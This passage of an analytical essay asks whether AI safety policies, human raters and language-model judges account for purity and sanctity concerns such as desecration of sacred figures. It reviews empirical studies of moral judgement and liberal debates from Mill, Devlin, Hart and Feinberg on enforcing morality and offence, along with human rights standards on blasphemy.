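Other taxonomies would give different answers. Uni-SafeBench's "Religion" category would probably cover the god and the scripture, as long as the filter treated the religion as orthodox. Google's Gemini definition might cover them as disrespectful, along with the imitation of the father. KORA's category on authority might apply to the advice about mourning if the son were a child and the chatbot encouraged him to reject his parents' guidance. None of these would settle whether the advice was bad, since an adult son may have good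 reasons to cut his hair.

### How far the omission claim holds

The claim that safety taxonomies omit purity and sanctity concerns is partly true. It is weakest if purity means restraint about sex and language, because most of the frameworks restrict explicit sex and a few restrict swearing. The companies' reasons may have nothing to do with purity, but their restrictions still cover much of the content that people with those concerns object to.

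The claim that AI safety taxonomies omit these concerns is much stronger for the sacred. Uni-SafeBench, an academic benchmark rather than a deployed filter, is the only framework here that clearly treats blasphemy as a violation. Roblox's "Religious Content" category might do so too, depending on what it covers. For the dead, the main exceptions are company rules about atrocities. For duties to a community, the claim fits Western companies better than Chinese ones, whose rules mostly protect the state.

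A clause about sacred figures in the longer guidance of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI would weaken the claim further, since that guidance affects what a model does even when the filter has no matching category. But the clause would also need examples to test it. Roblox has had a label for religious content since at least 2025, yet its public test set still contains no violations under that label.

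## Do raters and models judge by purity when the policy does not mention it?

Few written policies mention the sacred, but the people and models that apply them may bring in concerns the writers left out. A rater who believes a picture defiles a saint might mark it "extremely offensive" under a rule that covers only insults. A language model that scores outputs for harm might do the same, or it might pass a picture that most believers would condemn.

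Raters' concern for purity seems to affect their labels, but only slightly in the studies so far. Those studies used very little material about sacred things. Language models can tell purity from other moral concerns, but the weight they give it depends on the model, the language and the order of the options.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Much of the evidence on raters comes from the people who labelled comments for D3CODE. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 4,309 participants in 21 countries across eight regions. Each participant rated 40 English comments and then completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2). D3CODE describes a related dataset with the same number of participants and selection of comments, so it isn't an independent replication.

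Raters scored comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). The average score was 1.19 in Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere", a region that groups China with culturally related countries. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of these gaps is explained by differences in moral values. For example, if raters in one region call more comments offensive partly because they care more about purity, then purity explains part of the gap. Of the values tested, only care and purity explained a statistically significant part.

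| Measure | Care | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the regional difference that passes through the concern | -0.034 | -0.007 |
| The same, leaving out China | -0.043 | -0.015 |
| Rise in offence rating for each point a rater scores above their country's average | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The minus signs depend only on which region is used as the baseline. Purity's contribution is about a fifth the size of care's, or about a third without China, where raters gave unusually low offence ratings. Two raters in the same country who scored at opposite ends of the purity scale, four points apart, would differ by only about 0.2 points in their average offence ratings.

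Even that may overstate the effect of purity. Davani and colleagues tested each moral concern separately, and in most countries people who score high on purity also tend to score high on care. Some of purity's apparent effect may therefore be due to care. Some people also choose high numbers more readily than others, and they may do so both on the questionnaire and when rating comments.

Differences between individuals explained 39.5% of the variation in offence ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. But purity accounts for very little of that 39.5%. Purity scores within a country typically vary by about 0.8 points, so an effect of 0.05 per point would explain about 0.1% of the variation in ratings.

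Raters who share a moral profile don't necessarily label comments alike. For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues also sorted the raters into six groups whose members had similar scores on all six moral concerns. Members of only one group agreed with each other significantly more than with outsiders, and members of another agreed with each other less than with outsiders. By contrast, raters in six of the eight regions agreed significantly more with people from their own region.

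The written definition of extreme offensiveness, which half the raters received, slightly reduced the differences between regions, but they remained significant. The statistic for these differences was 15.22 among raters who received the definition and 18.95 among the rest. The comparison is between regions, so it can't show whether the definition also made raters rely less on purity.

Davani and colleagues then compared each rater's answers with scores from Perspective API, a commercial filter for toxic comments. Agreement between the two rose by 0.027 for each extra point a rater scored on care. They report no such link for purity. In the filter's training data, toxicity meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion, which has more to do with how people treat one another than with defilement.

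### How much of the material was sacred?

Purity could have a small average effect because raters seldom act on purity concerns, or because few of the comments they saw raised any. The way researchers chose the comments makes the second explanation plausible.

Davani and colleagues drew their 4,554 comments from two existing collections of social media posts labelled for toxicity. They picked half at random from comments that earlier labellers had tended to disagree on. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. An automatic tagger identified the last 10% as expressing moral sentiment, but it found very few such comments in the whole source. If the researchers spread these roughly 500 comments evenly over five moral concerns, they chose only about 100, or 2% of the total, for purity language.

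The religious comments that most divided the regions were not about desecration. In one, the writer asks whether majority support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions called it offensive, while most in the other four regions didn't. Some raters may have taken offence on behalf of gay people, and others at the suggestion that God's law is open to a vote, but both groups would have given the same answer. Another comment insulted believers by accusing Christian supporters of Donald Trump of defending a child predator.

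A strong effect on a few comments would look very weak when averaged over all of them. Suppose each extra point on a rater's purity score raised their offence rating of a desecrating comment by one point and did not affect their ratings of other comments. If one comment in twenty were desecrating, the average effect would be 0.05, the figure Davani and colleagues found. A tiny effect on every comment would give the same average. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking whether purity predicts ratings better for comments about sacred things, although the dataset may contain too few such comments.

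The comments were also in English. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that offensive material about the groups, celebrations and politics of particular regions is probably rarer in English data. A Sikh rater in India was therefore unlikely to see a comment mocking the gurus.

### What raters wrote about pictures

Raters' written comments can give the reasons for their judgments, which labels don't record. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people judge 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Other people had written the prompts to provoke unsafe images. Each rater saw about 50 images, said whether each was biased, sexually explicit or violent, and scored how harmful it was to themselves and to others. Raters could also explain their answers, and they left 5,372 comments.

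The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which of the six MFQ-2 concerns each comment expressed. It detected moral language in 24.4% of the comments but only 7.0% of the prompts, and none in the instructions given to raters. Raters were thus giving moral reasons without being asked to.

Purity language was associated with higher harm ratings, with a coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for care and 0.76 for equality. Images that drew purity or care language also produced slightly less agreement among raters (a coefficient of 0.04 for each), while the other four concerns had no significant link with agreement. One would expect this if some raters hold a concern strongly and others don't hold it at all.

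However, GPT-4o was poor at recognising purity. Wang and colleagues tested it on 5,000 Reddit posts that trained people had labelled, 456 of them as being about purity. GPT-4o found about 90 of those 456 and wrongly flagged about 200 others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant posts found with the share of flagged posts that were correct, was 0.24 out of 1 for purity, the lowest of the six concerns.

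Random mistakes of this kind would usually make the link with harm ratings look weaker than it is. But GPT-4o may have tended to mark any strongly worded comment as purity, which would make the link look stronger than it is, because people use strong words about images they consider harmful. The comments were also optional. A third of the raters wrote none, and 14% wrote more than 20 each, so a fairly small group supplied much of the evidence.

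The comments that the researchers counted as purity were mostly about sex. The prompt words most closely linked to these comments included "nudity", "naked", "revealing", "clothed" and "sexual". "Religious" was also among them, but it was linked to loyalty as well. One comment that GPT-4o marked as purity only noted nudity in a picture meant to show early pregnancy. The task already asked about sexually explicit images, so much of this purity language concerned something the policy did mention.

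Raters also called distorted faces and misplaced body parts "disturbing", even when the distortion was only a fault in the image. Neither a purity scale nor a safety taxonomy covers such distortions. If a rater made this remark about a badly drawn god, a developer would need to ask whether the rater objected to disrespect or to the drawing error.

### American raters and requests to a chatbot

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters' traits explain their judgements of requests to an AI assistant. They asked 100 Americans to assume that the assistant would answer helpfully and accurately, and to rate 150 requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). They chose many borderline requests, on which people were likely to disagree.

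Ten demographic traits and a summary of 21 psychological measures explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Allowing traits to combine, so that education could matter more for some people than for others, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the requests themselves, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%.

The study can't show how much purity contributed. Li and colleagues measured purity with an older version of the moral foundations questionnaire, but condensed all the psychological measures into three broad factors. One factor grouped purity with tradition and authority at one end, and had pleasure and excitement at the other. A person with a high score on this factor might care about purity, obedience or both.

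The evidence on religion is slightly clearer. How important religion was to raters didn't predict their harm ratings in general, but more religious raters gave more weight to sexual content. The effect was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of religiosity. Like the comments on pictures, it concerns chastity, not desecration.

To create these requests, Li and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each prompt in AIR-Bench 2024, from harmless to clearly harmful, and an algorithm selected the final 150. The list of risks behind AIR-Bench treats religion mainly as a characteristic of people who might suffer discrimination, so raters probably saw few requests about anything sacred.

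### Frozen chickens and American judges

Language models now do much of the work that raters used to do, so their judgements matter too. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 one-sentence stories, most about someone breaching a single moral concern. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Psychologists had already collected ratings of the same stories from a nationally representative sample of Americans.

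On average, the models judged breaches of sanctity, loyalty and authority less severely than the Americans did, and breaches of care, fairness and liberty more severely. The widest gap was on loyalty. Most companies' larger, more capable models were further from the human answers than their smaller ones. Kirgis names loyalty and authority, but not sanctity, as examples of concerns that the larger models discounted more.

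Kirgis can't say which stage of training produced the gap. Models from the same company gave similar answers, which could be an effect of the company's own fine-tuning. Models that judged breaches of care severely tended to do the same for breaches of sanctity. Kirgis thinks this is because every company tries to prevent toxic output, whatever other values its models express.

The models in this test included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, which newer models have since replaced. The stories are also an odd way to test how models treat the sacred. Kirgis's example of a sanctity violation is a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner, which is similar to the story Haidt used in Brazil and Philadelphia. A model could judge that act harmlessly eccentric and still refuse to draw a saint in sewage.

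The size of the gap also depends on whom the models are compared with. It was measured against one sample of Americans, and would probably be wider against Egyptians and narrower against the Irish. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports that a sample of 1,282 Norwegians averaged 20.0 for purity and 26.7 for care on scales from 6 to 36, so a model that ranked purity well below care would look ordinary in Norway.

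### Newer models and forced choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested newer models between January and April 2026, using stories from the same collection. They showed a model two acts at a time, such as one that breached sanctity and one that breached fairness, and asked which was morally worse. They grouped the stories into six blocks by how severe people had rated them, and presented every pair in both orders.

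The researchers wanted to know whether the models' choices fit any ranking. If a model judges breaches of care worse than breaches of sanctity, and breaches of sanctity worse than breaches of loyalty, it should also judge breaches of care worse than breaches of loyalty, a property called transitivity. If a model's choices aren't transitive, they form a cycle, and nobody can say where the model ranks sanctity.

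The researchers read the probability a model gave each answer before it produced any text. Each model had 12 sets of choices, one for each block in each order. The researchers counted a set as clearly ranked if the model gave one side of every pair a probability of at least 90% and the choices formed a consistent order.

| Model | Clearly ranked sets, out of 12 | Place of sanctity among seven concerns, averaging all sets |
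|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | Second |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | Second |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | Third |
| Grok 4.1 | 1 | Third |
| Llama 4 | 1 | No consistent ranking |

Under a looser test, where the model only had to favour the right side of each pair at least half the time, 36 of the 60 sets formed a ranking. Physical care came first or second in 78% of those rankings. Sanctity's rank varied more than any other concern's, ranging from first to last.

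The averages seem to conflict with Kirgis's results. All four models with a consistent average ranking put sanctity above fairness, yet if models take sanctity less seriously than Americans do and fairness more seriously, they should usually choose the unfair act as worse when the two stories are about equally severe. The newer models may differ from the older ones, or forced choices may elicit different judgments than separate ratings do. The stories may also have been poorly matched, since severity within a block could vary by about one point on a five-point scale.

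Wasson and colleagues give good reasons to distrust the averages. Swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one block, Grok ranked sanctity second of the seven concerns in one order and last in the other. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any single set of choices. A researcher who reported only the averages could conclude that these models give sanctity substantial weight, even though changing the order of the acts was enough to reverse the answer.

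People's answers to moral questions also depend on the order of the questions, so the models' inconsistency isn't unique to them. The researchers had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities, and they left out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide them. A model that reasons before answering might be more consistent.

Breaches of loyalty came last in all four average rankings. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) suggests a similar pattern for duties within a family. People's judgements changed a great deal when, for example, someone broke a law for a parent rather than a stranger, but many models' judgements changed less or changed inconsistently. Models may therefore give less weight than people do to Shweder's ethic of community, regardless of how much they give to the ethic of divinity.

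### Other languages and other cultures

American companies made most of the models in these tests, which might explain their Western answers. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the MFQ-2 to ten American and ten Chinese models, 20 times in each condition. They compared the results with the answers of 515 Americans and 517 Chinese people. Both sets of models answered more like the Americans, and they found no evidence that a model's country of origin affected its answers to this questionnaire.

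Asking in Chinese or telling the model that it came from China made its answers only slightly more similar to a Chinese person's. The average similarity between a model and a person was 0.207, where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. Matching the language to the person's nationality added 0.017, and matching the model's supposed nationality added 0.014.

The questionnaire doesn't distinguish Chinese from American respondents very well. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. The models leaned towards Americans substantially more than that, so the overlap doesn't account for their lean. That lean is measured across all six concerns, though, so a model could lean American without undervaluing purity. On purity itself, Haslett and colleagues cite Zewail and colleagues, who found that low purity ratings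 were part of the Western lean in GPT models.

Changing the language of a prompt changes purity scores, but not in a reliable direction. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), researchers gave models an older moral foundations questionnaire in six languages, and sanctity rose relative to the other concerns in Hindi, as it might if models adopted the values of Hindi speakers. But Haslett and colleagues also cite a study in which models scored purity higher in English and French than in Chinese and Japanese, which is hard to reconcile with a Western lean towards low purity. They conclude that a prompt's language affects a model's answers without aligning them with the people who speak it.

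Poor comprehension could be part of the problem. According to *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), earlier models struggled with negation and long sentences, particularly outside English. If a model misreads a statement about chastity, its purity score won't reflect its values.

Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular country can also flatten differences between cultures. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that people's answers to the MFQ-2 varied most between cultures on authority, loyalty and purity, but that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave answers closer to the middle. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found a similar flattening on topics such as divorce, but it tested very small, outdated models, including GPT-2. If larger models do the same, a developer who asks one to "answer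 as an Egyptian" will get a milder view of purity than most Egyptians hold.

### Can a questionnaire for people test a model?

People who strongly agree that the body is a temple probably behave differently from those who don't, but we can't assume the same of models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models an older moral foundations questionnaire and then asked them for advice on realistic dilemmas. The purity dilemmas came from Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o judged whether each piece of advice upheld the moral concern at stake.

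The models' questionnaire scores didn't predict their advice. The scores were fairly stable when the researchers made small changes in wording, but much less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. Wasson and colleagues found the same weakness with pairs of stories. A low purity score is therefore poor evidence of how a model will respond when a user asks for a desecrating picture.

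The advice test also has a weakness, because it relies on GPT-4o to recognise purity. When Wang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human labels, it missed most of the purity posts. It may have done better for Jung and colleagues, who gave it a different task and a different kind of text, but if it did not, its errors could hide a real link between scores and advice.

Models at least seem to have a concept of sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 open models as they processed moral stories. At each layer, a model represents text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for stories about sanctity and subtracted the average for other stories to get a "direction" for sanctity. They did the same for four other moral concerns.

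The researchers then had the models read Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. How the directions separated the posts broadly matched the human labels. When the researchers pushed a model's internal numbers along a direction, its moral answers shifted predictably, so the direction played a part in producing those answers. The separation existed before companies trained the models to follow instructions, though that training changed parts of it.

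Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that morality consists of several distinct concerns rather than harm alone. That is a large inference, because models learn from human writing, and people use different words to write about churches and sex than about theft. A model could separate these topics even if everyone who condemned them was thinking of harm. The result is more useful for AI policy, because it suggests that a model that rates a sanctity breach as mild probably still has the concept of sanctity.

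### When a model is the judge

Developers use language models to write training examples for filters, label outputs and score benchmarks. Uni-SafeBench, for instance, uses an AI judge to decide whether a response is safe. The judge can apply a policy that covers desecration clearly, but if the policy is vague, like the short Gemini definition that covers "disrespectful" content, the model's own biases may determine its verdict.

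When a single model labels a whole dataset, its leanings can affect all the labels. A large human panel will usually include someone who holds a minority concern, but a developer who asks one model the same question 24 times gets 24 answers from the same source. If that model discounts sanctity, the developer will see no dissenting labels that reveal the problem, and a filter trained on the labels will discount sanctity too. The labels may also look more reliable than a human panel's because they agree so closely.

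A judge may also follow its instructions literally. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, models barely changed their verdicts once a scenario contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, while people's verdicts changed a great deal. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions caused this difference. An order inside a story differs from a policy given to a judge, but if models treat the two alike, a model judging from a list of harms would be less likely than a human rater to object to something missing from the list.

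Order effects create a more practical problem for developers who ask a judge which of two responses is worse and then train a model to avoid that one. If one response defiles a scripture and the other insults a colleague, the verdict could depend on which came first. Developers can ask in both orders and discard the pairs where the answer changes. But models ranked sanctity less consistently than any other concern, so this precaution might remove many of the examples a filter would need to learn about desecration.

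A general model can predict people's harm ratings better than a specialised safety filter. Li and colleagues compared several systems' predictions with people's ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 was off by 0.263 on average, and WildGuard, a safety filter, by 0.364 when the researchers used its probabilities. WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts were off by 0.403, which was worse than random guessing at 0.386, partly because a yes or no can't match a rating in the middle of the scale.

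GPT-4.1's average error in predicting one person's ratings fell to 0.196 when Li and colleagues first showed it 100 of that person's other ratings. A written summary of the person's values helped less, with an error of 0.233. So a developer could bring a judge closer to a devout rater's standards by showing it that rater's past decisions. But 100 decisions about weapons, fraud and pornography would help it little in predicting how the rater would judge the saint in sewage.

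## Should an AI policy protect what people hold sacred?

Most AI policies do little to protect sacred things, and the raters and models that apply them only partly make up for this. Whether companies should do more is a moral question. Philosophers and judges have long argued over a close legal equivalent, which is whether a state may punish acts that violate religion or common morality but hurt nobody.

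### Mill and the harm principle

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power against one of its members only to prevent harm to others. On this view, nobody may stop a user from making the picture of the saint in sewage and keeping it on a laptop.

Mill tested the principle on a purity rule. He imagined a country whose Muslim majority bans pork for everyone because it finds pork revolting and sincerely believes God forbids it. The ban wouldn't be religious persecution, since no religion requires eating pork. Mill thought the only solid objection was that the public has no business interfering with personal tastes. Christians who would resent such a ban therefore can't demand laws against whatever revolts them.

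The usual reply is that the principle is only as clear as the word "harm". A believer who thinks the saint suffers sees a victim, though psychologists dispute whether all purity concerns involve a perceived victim. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) explains that the American philosopher Joel Feinberg later defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. That definition excludes hurt feelings alone, but it doesn't settle whether a saint in heaven has interests. A secular institution can answer that it can't check whether the saint is harmed, and that a rule based on the saint's suffering would bind people who have no reason to believe in that suffering.

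### Devlin and Hart on shared morality

In 1957 a British committee recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting adults, because some private immorality is "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin attacked that principle in his lecture *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959). He argued that people form a society by sharing ideas about good and evil, and that the society falls apart if they stop agreeing. He concluded that a society may defend its morality by law, as it defends its government against treason.

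Devlin found support in existing law. A murderer can't plead that the victim consented, even though someone who kills only on request is no danger to anyone else. He concluded that the law was protecting a principle, the sanctity of human life. He also denied that private vice is always harmless. One man who gets drunk at home every night may harm nobody else, but a country where half the population did so would be in trouble. Someone could extend this argument to AI by saying that one picture of a defiled saint changes nothing, but image generators could supply millions of them until people no longer treated anything as sacred.

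The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that whether a society may preserve itself depends on what sort of society it is. If its members are devoted to persecuting a racial or religious minority, its disintegration might be better than its survival. Hart distinguished "positive morality", the rules a group shares, from "critical morality", the principles used to judge those rules. Evidence that most people in a country condemn desecration describes their positive morality, but deciding whether anyone should enforce it requires critical morality.

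Devlin also gave little evidence that societies collapse when their morals change. The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* argues that people usually question only part of their shared morality at a time, so the rest can hold them together. Anyone who wants to restrict freedom to prevent such a speculative harm should have to prove the danger. But Mill himself thought every lasting society had "something which men agreed in holding sacred", even where the law let people dispute it.

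In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg (1987) judged that most readers would find Devlin's disintegration thesis indefensible, but he took more seriously Devlin's charge that liberals can't explain parts of the criminal law they would want to keep. In *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*, Lacey (2023) notes a recent revival of legal moralism, the view that the law may punish immorality as such. Cuypers defends a qualified moral conservatism.

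Devlin's own safeguards make his argument hard to apply to a global product. He would ask whether twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree, after discussion, that an act is immoral. Trump's picture of himself as Jesus drew negative reactions from 87% of Americans. If the same share of a population condemned a picture, the chance that twelve random jurors would all condemn it before discussion is only about 19%. For unanimity to be more likely than not, about 94% would have to condemn it. A jury drawn from Ireland, Japan and Egypt would agree on few rules about the sacred.

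Devlin also wanted lawmakers to tolerate as much freedom as they safely could, to act slowly and to respect privacy. In 1965 he publicly supported decriminalising private gay sex, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*. A moderation filter fits badly with his respect for privacy, because it can check every private request, whereas police seldom discover what people do at home. Uniform checking does avoid an abuse that Feinberg describes in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. Police could enforce laws against homosexuality only occasionally and at random, which created opportunities for blackmail.

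### People whom purity rules have hurt

Devlin thought deeply felt disgust was a good sign that an act had reached the limits of tolerance. Martha Nussbaum argues in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is a particularly bad guide to law. An angry person claims that someone has done damage, which other people can check, whereas a disgusted person wants to avoid contamination that may be imaginary. Nussbaum thinks people are uneasy about their own animal bodies, and that dominant groups have projected smell, slime and decay onto Jews, women, gay men and low castes to feel clean themselves.

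A policy that protects sacred things can end up protecting rules that degrade people. In 1927 B. R. Ambedkar and his supporters publicly burned the Manusmriti, an ancient Hindu text that sets out caste duties. Many orthodox Hindus would have called this desecration, but the protesters were rejecting a text that treated people like them as polluting. If a filter blocked every image of a burning scripture, a teacher from a caste the text degrades couldn't use one to illustrate a lesson about the protest.

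The policy would also refuse a convert who wanted to mock the food rules of a former religion, a woman who asked for a picture of herself at an altar where her church doesn't allow women, and a gay believer who wanted an icon of two male saints as a couple. Each refusal would favor the religious authority over the person that authority excludes.

Defenders of protection can reply that disgust isn't always contempt for an outcast. Devlin observed that hardly anyone could think of deliberate cruelty to animals without disgust. Reverence needn't involve disgust, and the evidence that disgust drives purity judgements is weak. The Sikhs who objected to Dhruv Rathee's flattering animation weren't calling anyone unclean. Nussbaum's argument is therefore stronger against a category for "impure content" than against a narrow rule about sacred figures. But even a narrow rule about scriptures would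 cover the burning of the Manusmriti unless it exempted critics, and someone would then have to decide who was a genuine critic.

### Feinberg's bus

Feinberg thought Mill's principle permitted too little restriction. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he asks readers to imagine a bus journey where other passengers do unpleasant but harmless things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023) quotes 31 of these stories. One passenger scratches a slate with his fingernails, another blows his nose on an American flag, and a third wears a T-shirt showing Christ on the cross above the words "Hang in there, baby!" In another story, the reader is a devout Catholic facing a banner with an abusive caricature of the Pope.

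Feinberg argued that such acts can restrict liberty even when they do no harm. As Simpson explains, they take over the attention of people who can't reasonably leave the place, much as a noisy neighbour does. Feinberg's offence principle holds that preventing serious offence to others is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if the prohibition would probably work and no equally effective measure would be less burdensome.

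Even a good reason for a restriction can be outweighed, so Feinberg proposed a test for weighing offence. Offence is more serious when it is intense, lasting and widespread, and less serious when people can easily avoid it or have consented to the risk. A lawmaker weighs this against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it, its value to society, and whether that person could do it where it would offend less, and gives special weight to free expression.

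The offence principle works best for nuisances, which offend people only when they see, hear or smell them. Feinberg also described "profound offence", which a person can feel just from knowing that something happens. People who feel it usually don't think of themselves as the victims, but are offended because they believe the act is wrong. A bad smell, by contrast, seems wrong only because it is unpleasant. A believer who learns that the saint picture is on a stranger's laptop feels profound offence.

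According to Feinberg, anyone who wants to punish such private acts can appeal to the offence principle or argue that the acts are wrong in themselves, which is legal moralism. The first argument usually fails because the offence of merely knowing about an unseen act is rarely serious enough to outweigh someone's liberty. Feinberg rejected legal moralism because it has the law act on outrage even when no rights are violated. MIT OpenCourseWare includes a question for students about how much he says to explain this rejection. The question is fair because legal moralists already deny that every wrong needs a victim.

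### When should offence count?

The offence principle has critics among liberals too. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, argue that displeasure isn't enough to justify a ban, however many people share it. Someone who hates a stranger's bright orange tie has no complaint unless they can give a further reason why wearing it is wrong. Otherwise, a state could ban begging if enough people found beggars irritating. Contempt for other people can be such a reason, because human dignity gives everyone a claim against being deliberately demeaned. An AI policy that applied this requirement would mostly end up with the existing rules against hate, which protect worshippers rather than what they worship.

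Simpson accepts that being offended can limit a person's liberty but argues that regulating offence may increase it by encouraging people to become easily offended. If chatbots refused every joke about a prophet, believers might come to regard any product that told one as abusive. Simpson presents the mechanism as plausible but does not measure its effect, so the argument is a reason for caution rather than proof that protection fails.

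In *Taking Profound Offence Seriously*, Cohen-Almagor (2020) argues for more protection. He criticises American courts for allowing Nazis to march in Skokie, a Chicago suburb where hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived. Survivors would have had to face the swastikas or hide at home, knowing that the march was passing nearby. He would restrict speech that directly and profoundly damages people's dignity, especially when the speaker intends the damage and the targets can't avoid the speech. He doesn't count offence at a mixed-race couple, because its racist motives give it no moral force.

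Cohen-Almagor's criteria could justify refusing to design a desecrating poster for the wall opposite a mosque. They give little support for refusing the same picture to a user who keeps it private, since no one is forced to see it. A defender of the sacred who wants to stop even private pictures needs an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings.

### Is autonomy only one outlook?

Shweder offers part of such an argument in a lecture that Heasman (2015) reports in *The cultural psychology of morality*. He compared a hospital that turns away a patient who can't pay with a widow who eats fish. Western liberals usually think turning the patient away is far worse, but some of the Hindus he had studied might not. He argued that the ethic of autonomy, which most researchers hold, is no more legitimate than the community-based moralities they study. By the same reasoning, a harm-only AI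 policy isn't neutral, because a developer who classes the saint picture as harmless has decided that offences against God don't count.

A liberal can accept much of this and still prefer harm-based rules for a shared product. Such rules needn't be a complete morality. A Hindu and an atheist can both use a chatbot that refuses to help with murder, and each can follow stricter rules at home, but they can't comfortably share one that refuses to give widows fish recipes. Shweder's argument also leaves open who speaks for a culture. Many of the Druze women in Wainryb's research thought their own community's restrictions were unfair.

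This reply doesn't make the burdens equal. An atheist loses little under a rule that permits desecration, while a devout user has to share a product with people who use it to make pictures the devout consider gravely wrong. Shweder is right that a policy can treat everyone alike and still suit one moral outlook better than others.

### What human rights standards allow

The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on free expression. In General Comment 34 (2011), it states that blasphemy laws and other bans on showing disrespect for a religion are incompatible with the treaty. The exception is advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, which the treaty requires states to prohibit. Such laws may not favour one religion over another or punish criticism of religious leaders and doctrines.

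The Rabat Plan of Action (2012), which experts drew up in a UN process, lists six factors for courts to consider when deciding whether incitement is serious enough for criminal punishment: the context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. It also recommends that states repeal blasphemy laws, but adds that some speech that deserves no legal penalty still raises concerns about tolerance and civility.

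The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a different treaty, has given states more room to restrict speech about religion. In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), it found that Austria had not violated a woman's freedom of expression by fining her €480 for disparaging religious doctrines. She had suggested at public seminars that Muhammad was a paedophile because of his marriage to Aisha. The court accepted that Austria had balanced her rights against others' right to have their religious feelings protected, and had acted to preserve religious peace.

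That ruling lets a state punish some attacks on a revered figure but doesn't require it to. The court limited this power in *Rabczewska v. Poland* (2022), when it ruled in favour of a pop singer whom Polish courts had fined for saying that the Bible's authors had been drinking wine and smoking weed. The European court and the UN committee disagree about whether religious feelings can justify punishment, but neither would support a general ban on irreverence.

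### When the speaker is a company's product

These standards mainly restrict states. Hart thought legal enforcement needed special justification because it punishes offenders and coerces everyone else by threat, and a company that declines a request does neither. The user can still draw the saint by hand or use another model. A human illustrator may also turn down the commission without explaining how the picture would cause harm, and a company whose model would make the picture is more like that illustrator than like a shop selling pencils.

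The comparison with an illustrator weakens as a company grows. Thousands of illustrators have different scruples, while a few companies serve a large share of AI users and often borrow one another's safety categories. If these companies all refused to mock a religion, a dissenter with little money or technical skill might find no good alternative. A government could also ask a company to refuse what the government itself may not lawfully ban, and then the company wouldn't be acting on its own conscience.

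Mill's principle, which *Mill's Harm Principle* reproduces in full, limits "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as the power of the state. But *On Liberty* allows people to use disapproval against someone who hurts others or shows them too little consideration, even where the law should not intervene. A model may therefore remark that a sketch will upset some people, but if it lectures every user who questions a religion, it begins to exert the social pressure Mill feared.

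The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) make companies responsible for respecting human rights, though they aren't legally binding. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, argued in 2018 that social media companies should base their content rules on human rights law. An AI company that did the same could refuse to produce incitement and would have a good deal of room for courtesy, but it would have a reason not to impose a general ban on blasphemy.

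### Does respect require belief?

A company can respect a sacred norm without thinking it true. Devlin argued that monogamy binds a non-Christian in England because the society has adopted it, whether or not Christianity is true. An atheist may take off her shoes in a temple out of consideration for the worshippers. This kind of respect is for people, and a believer may reasonably want respect for the god as well. Such respect also has limits, since the atheist can take off her own shoes without agreeing that the temple should keep menstruating women outside.

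Moral disagreement alone doesn't establish moral relativism, the view that no norm is true except relative to a culture. Some disputes are about facts, such as whether a son's meal can endanger his father's soul. Even where people agree on the facts, one side may be mistaken, as defenders of slavery were.

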